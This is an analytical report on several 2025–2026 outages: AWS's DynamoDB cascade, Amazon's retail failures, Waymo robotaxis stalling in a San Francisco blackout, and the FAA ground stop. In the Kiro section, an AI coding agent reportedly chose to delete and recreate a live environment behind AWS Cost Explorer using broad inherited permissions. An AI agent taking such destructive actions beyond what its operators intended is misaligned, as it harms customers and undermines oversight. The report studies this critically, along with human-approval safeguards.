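| 14:20 | AWS's end time for the event |

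AWS's EC2 service rents out virtual servers that run on Amazon's physical machines. A management system keeps a temporary record, called a lease, for each physical machine and must renew it every few minutes. It cannot place new virtual servers on a machine that has no lease. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired throughout the first two and a half hours of the outage. Virtual servers that were already running continued to work.

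When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to renew a very large number of leases. Many attempts timed out before it could finish them, and it added further attempts to the queue. An example with invented numbers shows how such a system can stop making progress. Suppose it can renew 100 leases a minute and each request expires after 10 minutes. If 10,000 requests arrive together, it completes 1,000 before the other 9,000 expire. New requests for those 9,000 leases then join the queue behind the expired ones. If the system still processes expired requests, clearing them takes 90 minutes, by which time the new requests have expired too, so it keeps working at full capacity without renewing any leases.

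Emptying the queue and admitting 900 requests at a time would solve the problem in this example, because each batch would take nine minutes. AWS's engineers did something similar when they limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which cleared its queues. They had no established procedure for this situation and tried several other measures first, taking care not to make things worse.

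The backlog then moved to the system that sends network settings to new servers. Without those settings, a new server could start but not communicate properly. As a result, the health checks on AWS's load balancers, which share traffic among servers, marked working equipment as faulty. The checks removed it from service, then put it back when the next check succeeded. The constant changes overloaded the checking system, and an automatic response took more working equipment out of service. Engineers switched that response off at 09:36 to bring the equipment back. Like the relays in Ohio, the automatic response suited an isolated fault but removed capacity that the wider system needed.

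Customers also could not start new tasks on several of AWS's computing services, and people calling businesses that used its call-centre software heard busy tones or silence. Some customers could not sign in. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplied account data then sent invalid responses, and the site blocked legitimate users. If that system had sent no response, the site would have bypassed it. Repairs to some databases continued until 04:05 on 21 October.

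Using a second region would have helped some customers. Those who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still reach them, though updates to and from Virginia arrived late. But some functions shared across regions depended on Virginia, and a defect in one AWS database product prevented certain users in every region from signing in to it.

DynamoDB had been overloaded before. AWSInsider's *AWS Details DynamoDB Outage, Preventive Measures* (2015) describes a six- to eight-hour disruption in which a brief network fault led to overload in a service that tells storage servers which data they hold. Microsoft's long outage of November 2026 also involved overloaded servers. Normal testing can miss this risk because a system that handles its daily load may fail when every delayed request arrives at once.

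After the October outage, AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also planned to test the recovery of its server-management system, limit incoming work based on queue length, and cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks. The cap would limit the capacity lost when those checks are wrong.

### The Kiro incident of December 2025

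In July 2025, AWS launched Kiro, an AI coding tool that can also act on live systems. In mid-December, engineers let it make changes to a system behind AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. The main public account of what followed is *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times article that relied on unnamed employees. Amazon published a reply the day after the article appeared.

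| Question | Employees' account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| What was the agent allowed to do? | It had the same permissions as its operator | The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
| Who approved the change? | Engineers let the agent proceed without a second person's approval | Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon did not say whether it asked here |
| What did the agent do? | It chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | The reply does not describe its actions |
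| How long did the interruption last? | 13 hours | It was "brief" |
| What caused it? | The agent resolved an issue without human intervention | Misconfigured access controls |

Both sides agree that the effect was small compared with that of the October outage. Amazon says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers contacted it about the problem. GeekWire reports that the region is in mainland China. The public accounts do not explain why recovery took so long, or how engineers divided the 13 hours between finding the problem and rebuilding the environment.

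Employees also described an earlier disruption involving an older tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first told the Financial Times that this disruption had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was denying only that it happened in AWS.

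### Access error or AI error

Amazon mainly argues that a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any tool, or with a person typing commands. This is true of the permissions. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* describes an outage that involved no AI in February 2017, when an authorised employee following an established procedure mistyped part of a command and removed far more servers than intended.

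Kiro's permissions allowed it to delete the environment, but they do not explain why it did. A person with the same access might have tried a smaller repair, or asked a colleague before deleting something that customers were using. Neither "user error" nor "AI error" fully describes the incident, because the agent selected the deletion and people had given it the access to do so.

Several kinds of evidence would help to settle how much each contributed:

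- A log of the session would show the task the engineer set, the commands Kiro ran, and any requests for authorisation. If the engineer approved a request that clearly described the deletion, Amazon's account would be much stronger. If Kiro never asked, or asked in vague terms, the design of the tool would bear more of the blame.
- The role's settings, compared with what AWS had intended, would show whether the excess permissions made the deletion possible. If the intended role also allowed it, correcting the role would not have prevented the incident.
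- Engineers could give Kiro the same task many times in a copy of the environment and count how often it chose deletion. They could give the task to experienced colleagues for comparison.
- Incident rates for similar changes made with and without AI would test Amazon's statement that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools.

Amazon's internal post-mortem of the event may contain some of this information. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an issue has broad and significant customer impact, so an incident in which an agent does limited damage can stay private even if it reveals a serious weakness. Several employees gave a detailed account, but outsiders cannot check it against the logs.

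### The retail outages of March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not complete purchases or see their account details. Amazon attributed the failure to a faulty software deployment. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the failure was one of four serious incidents in a week. Amazon examined the outages at its regular technology meeting on 10 March.

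The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note for that meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not fully established safeguards. Roytburg, citing the newspaper's comparison of two versions of the note, reports that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. The documents alone do not show whether the removal was meant to correct a mistake or avoid embarrassment.

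In a second public reply, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems had allowed the engineer's error to have too broad an effect. That reasonably explains the size of the outage, but by Amazon's own account the bad advice contributed to it. Whether this was automation bias depends on what other information the engineer had, which Amazon has not disclosed.

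The briefing note is also weak evidence that AI made outages more common. Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding every week, so AI-assisted changes would appear in many incidents even if they were no riskier than others. The company had also cut thousands of jobs, and some engineers blamed the cuts for a rise in urgent incidents. Amazon disputes that explanation.

### New approval rules

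After the Kiro incident, Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Stack pointed out that the company did not say who counted as a peer, or whether the rule covered access by an agent. According to *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a report in The Verge, Kiro's changes already normally needed approval from two people. If so, requiring review was less important than preventing roles with broad permissions from bypassing it.

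The approval rules in Amazon's retail business are less clear. The Financial Times, citing the briefing note, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important systems, with two reviews and written documentation before each deployment. These accounts may be compatible, since a rule for all changes to certain systems would apply whether or not engineers used AI. Such a rule would also be easier to enforce than one for AI-assisted changes, because reviewers would not have to establish how much an AI tool had contributed.

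Requiring more reviews does not guarantee closer scrutiny, because an engineer who approves dozens of mostly harmless requests from an AI agent each day may develop alert fatigue, as Citigroup's traders apparently did with their pop-up warnings.

By August 2026 Amazon's agents were doing more work with less supervision. InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026) describes a tool that lets several agents investigate incidents or move software between systems without active supervision. It had more than 39,000 users inside Amazon, according to ETN's *AWS tuo agenttikoodarinsa kaikkien käyttöön*. Its safeguards include a sandbox that restricts what agents can reach, a list of commands blocked by default, and a signed log of their actions. The sandbox and blocked commands can limit agents even when nobody is watching, and the log could provide the kind of evidence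 the public lacks about the December incident.

### What changed with an AI agent

Conventional automation was already dangerously fast without an AI agent. The DNS clean-up removed DynamoDB's addresses immediately, and nobody could have reviewed each of its routine updates in time. An agent can carry out a chosen repair faster than an engineer working by hand, but no public record gives the timing of Kiro's actions.

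Predictability changed more. The Enactors followed fixed rules, so AWS could reconstruct their unlikely, unforeseen collision and remove the fault. An agent such as Kiro chooses its own steps, so a fix that stops it from deleting one environment may not prevent a different harmful action elsewhere. The employee who called the AI incidents "entirely foreseeable" could still be right, because people can foresee that an agent with broad permissions will eventually misuse them, even if they can't predict how.

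Engineers can review the rules of conventional automation before the program runs, but much of the review of an agent has to happen when it proposes an action. In December that step was missing or inadequate. Kiro also received permissions that AWS had assigned to a person. An organisation may give an engineer wide access because it trusts their judgement about when to use it, but that trust does not automatically extend to a tool acting for them.

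In both the October and December outages, software with permission to delete something removed part of a working service, and people had to restore it. Limiting how much any program may delete at once would help in both cases, as would checking immediately before deletion that nothing is still using the target.

One way to reduce the risk is to let agents investigate but require a person to approve any changes. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an agent that diagnosed a fault in Kiro's own service in under 14 minutes and left an engineer to decide what to do. Of the agent's actions, 96.9 per cent were read-only, so people would need to approve about three in a hundred. Somarouthu works on the service and chose a successful example, so the account does not show how often the diagnoses are wrong. The agent also relies on internal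 wikis and old incident notes, as the retail engineer's tool did in March. Read-only access would have prevented the deletion in December, but it would not stop an engineer from acting on advice from an outdated page.

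## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025: too many requests for too few people

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes across the city. Waymo already had a safeguard like the one Amazon tightened after the Kiro incident. When a car's software had low confidence about a dark signal, a person had to confirm that the car could go ahead. That evening the cars sent requests faster than people could answer them.

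### How a car crosses a dark junction

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, so it stops, gives way to vehicles that arrived first, and then crosses. Sometimes the software first sends a request to a remote assistant, a person in an operations centre, to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to cross. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services in the state, that the car then waits until an assistant has dealt with the request. Assistants usually do so promptly.

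Remote assistants answer specific requests from the cars, and the software can use or reject their advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They do not drive the cars or watch particular ones. After answering a request, an assistant returns to a common pool and takes the next one from whichever car needs help. The tasks range from checking that a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that each request goes to someone certified for that type of task, and that a specialist team in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police.

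At that time, about 70 assistants, including the specialist team, were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Roughly half worked in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. This ratio can work because the cars seldom need help at the same moment. Waymo told Markey that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone replies. But a car that needed confirmation at a dark signal did not move until someone answered.

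### The afternoon and evening

Waymo's filing gives most of the times below. The fire call and the first complaint come from a local news report reposted by Lightsource.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some traffic signals are already dark, but Waymo's cars have few problems with them |
| About 14:15 | The fire department receives a call about the substation |
| About 14:30 | Someone tells 311, the city's non-emergency line, that a Waymo has stopped at a dark signal |
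| About 15:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual volume |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the removal of cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

According to The Voice of San Francisco, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that problems with the robotaxis began "almost immediately". But Waymo says the backlog of requests began at about 17:00. Both may be right, because a few stalled cars can cause trouble for the city long before requests exceed what the assistants can handle. If so, the early stoppages were a warning that Waymo could have acted on before the backlog formed.

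Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the power cut, reported that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It attributed the stoppages to a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation.

The county transportation authority, SFCTA, found that at least three Waymo cars had directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters found roads blocked on the way to two fires, one at the substation. The magazine Fast Company investigated city records, and GSMinfo's Ukrainian summary of that investigation, *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, describes six Waymos blocking a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven closing a road at Alamo Square.

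Waymo has a hotline for emergency workers to report such problems. City staff called it 31 times that day, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives said the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The city therefore found it hardest to reach Waymo when the most cars were in the way. It is unclear how much the same people handled both car requests and hotline calls, but the specialist team that deals with emergency services is part of the 70.

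Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually asked Waymo's chief executive directly to take the cars off the streets. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes him as saying, "They complied." Waymo's filing presents the suspension as the company's own response to conditions and does not mention the mayor. Neither account gives the time of his call, so it is hard to tell how much the call influenced the decision.

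### 829 cars and 1,593 stops

SFCTA almost certainly misread Waymo's data when it wrote that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" had stalled. Only 829 of the company's cars operated in the affected area at any time between 12:00 and 23:00, but they logged 1,593 "stoppage events". The CPUC defines such an event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, so one car could have several.

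The number of stops is an imperfect measure of the disruption. It includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion, and Waymo says it cannot be certain that every stopped car needed help. But the count leaves out stops under two minutes and treats a three-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one. Waymo would not tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic. It had also tried to keep the number of stops confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that Waymo's representative cited "trade secret" concerns at a CPUC conference in January, three weeks before the filing disclosed the figure.

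More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals, which is 3.95 per cent of the 1,593 stops, so the two sources' figures are consistent. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way of traffic. Emergency workers moved at least two, although Carroll said city staff had to move many.

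Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings, which supports Waymo's claim that its cars handled most dark junctions successfully. But one stopped car can hold up everyone behind it, so streets can be blocked even when most crossings succeed.

### How the queue grows

Waymo has not published how many requests arrived each minute or how long they took to answer, so the following illustration uses invented numbers, except for the 70 assistants. That figure overstates how many people were available to answer any given request from San Francisco, because the assistants served every city where Waymo operated and not all of them could handle every request.

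Suppose each request takes one minute, so 70 assistants can answer 70 a minute. If 100 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute and reaches 600 after 20 minutes. A request sent at that point waits 600 ÷ 70, or about 8.6 minutes, before an assistant looks at it. If arrivals then fall to 50 a minute, the assistants need another 30 minutes to clear the backlog, so delays last until 50 minutes after the surge began.

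A real backlog would level off, because a car that is already waiting does not send a new request at the next junction. The table shows where a fleet of 800 cars would settle, depending on how long a car can typically drive before it needs help. It again assumes 70 assistants and one minute per request.

| Driving time between requests | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
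| 16 minutes | About 750 | About 50 | 1 minute |
| 8 minutes | 560 | 240 | 3.4 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 280 | 520 | 7.4 minutes |

In the middle row, 800 moving cars would send 100 requests a minute, but the assistants can answer only 70. Cars accumulate at junctions until almost a third of the fleet has stopped. The 560 cars still moving then send 70 requests a minute, so the queue stops growing.

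Blocked streets could move the fleet from the middle row to the bottom one. A robotaxi waiting at a junction blocks the lane, and another behind it may need advice on how to get past. Detours may also take cars through more dark junctions. Both effects shorten the time between requests. If that time halves, the number of stopped cars more than doubles, and they block more streets.

The order in which people answer requests matters too. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, saw some robotaxis blocking others in images from that Saturday. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause worse delays than a shortage of staff alone. For example, if assistants first answer three robotaxis stuck behind a fourth, they spend three minutes without moving any of them. Answering the front car first might free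 all four, but the system would have to recognise that the requests were connected. In October 2025, AWS's servers similarly worked through requests that could no longer succeed.

### A check that every car shares

A remote assistant gives each car a separate check on its software's judgement, but the whole fleet shares the same assistants, and hundreds of cars may need them at once for the same reason. Waymo runs four operations centres, and if one goes down, its work moves to the others. That helps when a centre loses power, but not when cars that all follow the same rule send a surge of requests during the same power cut.

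The distance between Waymo's cars and its remote staff doesn't explain the stoppages. Cars were waiting minutes for a free assistant, so an extra tenth of a second in transmission made no practical difference. Public debate has nevertheless often concentrated on the quality of the connection. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, criticises Waymo for the longer transmission delay to its staff abroad, a median of 250 milliseconds each way compared with 150 for its US centres. At the March hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's legislature, asked how Waymo could justify relying on people in the Philippines during an emergency. There may be other good reasons to worry about distance, such as unfamiliarity with local roads.

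A car also needs something safe to do when nobody answers. Waymo told Markey that its cars can keep driving to a suitable place to pull over if they lose communication with the assistants. A car in a long queue for help still has a connection, however, and on 20 December some cars waited at the junction. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, gave the senator a broader commitment that its trucks should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if an assistant fails to respond "for whatever reason". Pulling over is harder in a crowded city, where there may be no free space at the kerb.

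Smith thinks the answer should affect how regulators and engineers classify these vehicles. Under the industry's standard levels of automation, a level 3 car relies on a person to take over when it gets into difficulty, and a level 4 car does not. He argues that level 3 may be the more accurate label for a car that pauses in a live traffic lane while it waits for help, in a way that a human driver would not. This matters for Waymo, which describes its cars as fully autonomous.

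### Fewer confirmations

Waymo decided to reduce the number of requests. It had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. It can now mark a region as being without power, so that cars there cross dark signals with fewer requests. It has also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about failed signals. Without one, assistants who each handle one request at a time may not notice that hundreds of cars are sending the same request.

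In the illustration, doubling the driving time between requests from 8 to 16 minutes would nearly eliminate the queue. But each request that Waymo removes also means that a car crosses a junction without a person checking. Junctions are harder to judge in a power cut because other drivers may not stop, pedestrians may cross unpredictably, and police officers may direct traffic by hand, as they did in San Francisco that day.

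Officers often direct traffic during power cuts, as Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, and a crash in May 2026 shows how a robotaxi can fail to follow their instructions. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the recall that followed, a Waymo correctly stopped for an officer directing traffic, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. The software did not retain the instruction to stop, so when the junction ahead looked clear, the car set off without a signal from the officer and collided with another vehicle. Waymo told US regulators that this was the only collision it had linked to the fault, and it finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

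The published accounts of the crash do not mention whether the car requested a confirmation or would have done so under the old rules, so the crash is not evidence that fewer confirmations made the cars less safe. Human confirmation also does not always prevent mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into an incident in which a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an assistant gave the car incorrect information.

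Whether Waymo's change is good depends mainly on how often assistants stopped the software from making an unsafe crossing. Suppose a power cut would have produced 2,000 requests under the old rules. If assistants would have prevented an unsafe crossing in one case out of 500, removing all of those requests would allow four unsafe crossings. That might be acceptable if it kept ambulance routes clear. At one in 20, it would allow 100, and Waymo should keep the confirmations and shorten the queue another way. Waymo presumably knows the real rate, but none of the seven companies that Markey asked would disclose even how often their assistants intervene.

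### Suspending the service sooner

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, described the stoppages as an "operational management failure" in an interview quoted by Fortune. He saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once and should have suspended its service as soon as they began to have problems.

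This would have reduced the queue without removing any checks. In the illustration, 400 cars that each needed help every 8 minutes would send at most 50 requests a minute, which 70 assistants could handle. Passengers would have had fewer robotaxis at a time when the city's rail services were also reduced. Cars returning to the depot would still have had to cross dark junctions, so the benefit would have been greatest if Waymo had acted before the backlog formed.

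Waymo gave the hearing two reasons for waiting to pause its service. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, said that the company's protocol was to get passengers to their destinations, so it did not immediately cancel trips. Chinmay Jain, a product director, said that the power company's estimates of when supply would return had been too optimistic. The first reason explains why Waymo did not stop cars with passengers in them, but the company could have refused new bookings while finishing existing trips. The second is a more persuasive explanation for the delay in the early afternoon than for the delay in the 55 minutes after requests surged.

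Carroll's main complaint was that emergency workers had become "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo. The company's representatives agreed that the city relied too heavily on its first responders to remove disabled cars. Cooper accepted responsibility for the poor communication. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports Cooper as saying that Waymo now keeps a line open to the city during large events. The company has also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for deciding which problems to handle first. Mahmood also wanted more staff, and contrasted the 53-minute hold with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. Waymo did not say when it would increase its capacity.

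San Francisco cannot compel Waymo to do so, because the state regulates robotaxis. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman's argument that, after a poor response to a power cut, regulators should require "some sort of proof" that a company could handle an earthquake. Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rule-making, because the cars had coped with most signals and the company had already identified improvements. This argument relies heavily on improvements designed for a power cut. An earthquake could also block roads and interrupt mobile networks, and knowing that the traffic lights are out would not help a car get around rubble.

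### Other fleet stoppages in 2026

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) gives no more specific cause. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) reports that videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stationary cars from behind, though police had no reports of injuries. The cars seem to have stopped because of a shared fault rather than to wait for advice. Their passengers still had to wait for help, and one needed 30 minutes to reach customer support, according to a journalist quoted by ForkLog (2026). China suspended new robotaxi licences after the failure, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

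*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes another stoppage in the city, on the Fourth of July, when Waymos idling in holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked the streets for hours. The stranded cars added to the congestion. More remote assistants could not have fixed this, because a car with an empty battery cannot move.

Then, on 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets around the Bay Area. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that one Waymo blocked a flooded junction in San Francisco and another stood disabled on a flooded road. Waymo paused its service at about 11:00. It had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, and Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) notes that another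 drove into one in Atlanta after a software update. Much as with dark signals, Waymo must make its cars cautious enough to avoid endangering people without making them stop so readily that they block streets emergency crews may need.

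## The US ground stop of 13 November 2026: an upgrade that overloaded the air traffic network

On the afternoon of Friday 13 November 2026, a technician was installing a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, when messages began to flood the network that carries radar and radio to US air traffic controllers. About 20 minutes after the first signs of trouble, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, stopped departures across the country. The stop lasted more than four hours, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The FAA had acted sooner than Waymo in San Francisco, which waited almost an hour after requests surged before suspending its service.

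### Old lines and new routers

The FAA's 22 en route centres direct aircraft at high altitude. Controllers there can see and talk to distant aircraft because radars and radio antennas at remote sites send them signals over a telecommunications network. L3Harris, a technology contractor, has maintained this network for more than two decades.

Much of the network uses time-division multiplexing, which gives each signal a fixed, repeating time slot so that several can share a wire. The Los Angeles Times' *What caused the national ground stop?* (2026) describes the technology as dated and still running mostly on copper wire. Newer networks break data into addressed packets, which travel whenever there is room.

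L3Harris is replacing the copper lines with optical fibre, partly because some of them are due to be discontinued. By December 2025 the FAA had converted more than a third of its copper lines, according to FedScoop's *FAA head details air traffic control modernization progress, next steps* (2025). By November 2026, according to L3Harris, over 70 per cent of the planned move was complete.

During the change, old and new equipment have to work together, and the device at El Dorado was meant to translate between them. It came from Juniper Networks, part of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). The FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers to Juniper devices. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that L3Harris had installed 400, with only 69 in operation.

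### From El Dorado to 17 centres

Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, gave a House subcommittee a preliminary account on 1 December:

1. On 21 October, an L3Harris technician tried to install the device at El Dorado, failed and suspended the work.
2. He returned on 13 November and had trouble again. He did not realise that the main fibre line had a fault, which prevented the router from configuring itself properly.
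3. He "forced it through".
4. The router then set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line.
5. The flood spread through the network and made radio and radar unstable at the en route centres.

The FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second. Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday* points out that a modern network could handle far more, but the FAA's older equipment could not.

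Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that the data had travelled in a loop. Officials have not published the details, but loops are dangerous because routers can keep forwarding the same message to each other. If each trip also doubles the number of messages, a single message becomes 1,024 after ten trips.

Staff at the Indianapolis centre first noticed the problem, which eventually affected 17 of the 22 centres and several of the facilities that guide aircraft near airports. Investigators traced the flood to El Dorado and to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. According to IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*, Duffy said the Texas equipment began flooding the network when the Arkansas router came on.

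Early reports differ on the timing. WOKV's *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* puts the first instability at 15:36 Eastern time, the order to stop departures at 15:54 and its end at 20:15. CBS News' *A timeline of Trump administration's response to FAA ground stop* gives 15:36 for the order itself, probably confusing it with the first instability. The Los Angeles Times gives shortly after 12:30 and around 17:15, which fit if they are in Pacific time. By WOKV's times, the stop lasted 4 hours and 21 minutes. Reports of nearly five hours may count from the first instability.

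The early reports also seemed to disagree about whether Juniper or Cisco had made the routers at fault, but both companies' equipment was involved. *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation* (Burke, 2026) quotes Duffy's explanation that the new router flooded the network and that Cisco equipment from 2001 could not handle the load.

### Did any part fail?

HPE said its devices "did not fail" and that the one at El Dorado had worked as the installer configured it. L3Harris said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent change from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. If both companies are right, the accident resembles the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which was probably destroyed by the interaction of parts that each behaved as expected.

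Bedford's account is different because it includes a broken part, the fibre line. The fault should have stayed local, and the site had a backup line. But the backup let the flood spread to the rest of the network. Controllers had trouble at times with both their primary and backup lines, according to Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground stop* (2026). This was a common-mode failure, since both lines depended on the same overloaded network.

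"Incompatible" and "misconfigured" may describe the same mistake, because a setting that is harmless among new routers can be wrong for a network that still contains old ones. The choice of word matters mainly for blame. L3Harris has an interest in calling the problem an incompatibility that years of testing had missed, and HPE has an interest in blaming the installer. Duffy, who wants $50 billion from Congress to modernise air traffic control, first emphasised the age of the equipment. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that by 2 December he was calling the accident "our vendor's error", although he also admitted that the FAA should have supervised L3Harris better. Bedford said the event had exposed a design flaw, which seems fair, because one installation at a remote site should not be able to disrupt 17 centres.

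L3Harris had put 68 devices of the same model into operation without trouble. AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell asked why the one at El Dorado was different. The fibre fault is a plausible answer for El Dorado, but it does not explain why Amarillo's device also malfunctioned. If the 69 devices in operation were those 68 and the one at El Dorado, then Amarillo's was among the 68 that had "worked", and it malfunctioned only when another router triggered it.

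Even without Amarillo, 68 successes would be limited evidence of safety. If each installation had a one in 50 chance of causing a flood, 68 in a row would still pass without one about a quarter of the time, yet 3,600 installations would cause 72 floods on average. The real risk surely varies from site to site, so testing the device on a faulty line with old routers attached would reveal more than another 68 installations on good lines.

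Some of Bedford's account also needs confirmation. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* reports that the FAA had been unable to interview the technician, so Bedford's claim about what the technician did not realise must rest on other evidence. Duffy said L3Harris had refused to hand over its network logs. The company replied that FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since 14 November. Both statements could be true if the FAA could read the logs but not copy them. On 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring, and to audit the FAA's oversight.

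It is also unclear who will fix the software. L3Harris said it had asked "the router manufacturer", which it did not name, for a change, and HPE said nobody had asked it for one. For now, the FAA has paused further installations and switched off the broadcasting function on the two routers and about 60 similar ones.

The same network had failed before because of a router setting. In November 2009, a configuration problem in Salt Lake City disrupted flight planning for about four hours, although radar and radio kept working (FlightSource, *FAA Says Computer Glitch is Fixed*, 2009). The outage delayed 820 flights, and the inspector general traced it to a router that a technician from Harris, which later became part of L3Harris, had misconfigured (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026).

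### Halting flights to gain time

The ground stop was a human decision. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds remained reliable, and controllers could have tried to keep traffic moving. Duffy said being unable to see and talk to aircraft immediately was a risk "we're unwilling to tolerate".

Air traffic is tightly coupled because an aircraft in flight has to keep moving and eventually land. By stopping departures, the FAA moved the delay to the ground, where aircraft can wait at a gate, and gave controllers fewer aircraft to handle as those in the air landed. Medical flights could continue, and the FAA decided on incoming international flights case by case.

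A ground stop reduces traffic gradually because it doesn't affect flights already in the air. About 3,500 were airborne when the FAA ordered this one. If every flight lasted two hours and departures had been steady, half of them would land within an hour and the rest within the next. Controllers would therefore still have a heavy workload when the signals were least reliable and the cause was unknown, which is a good reason to order a stop early.

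L3Harris repaired the network by blocking the El Dorado and Amarillo sites; stopping flights had not fixed it. Cutting off one radio site and one radar site is much less disruptive than halting a country's departures, but engineers had to find the two sites first. CBS News says officials had identified the problem by the fourth hour, so the search probably took up much of the stop. Duffy blamed L3Harris for inadequate monitoring. Better monitoring could have shortened the stop considerably, though it might not have prevented the flood.

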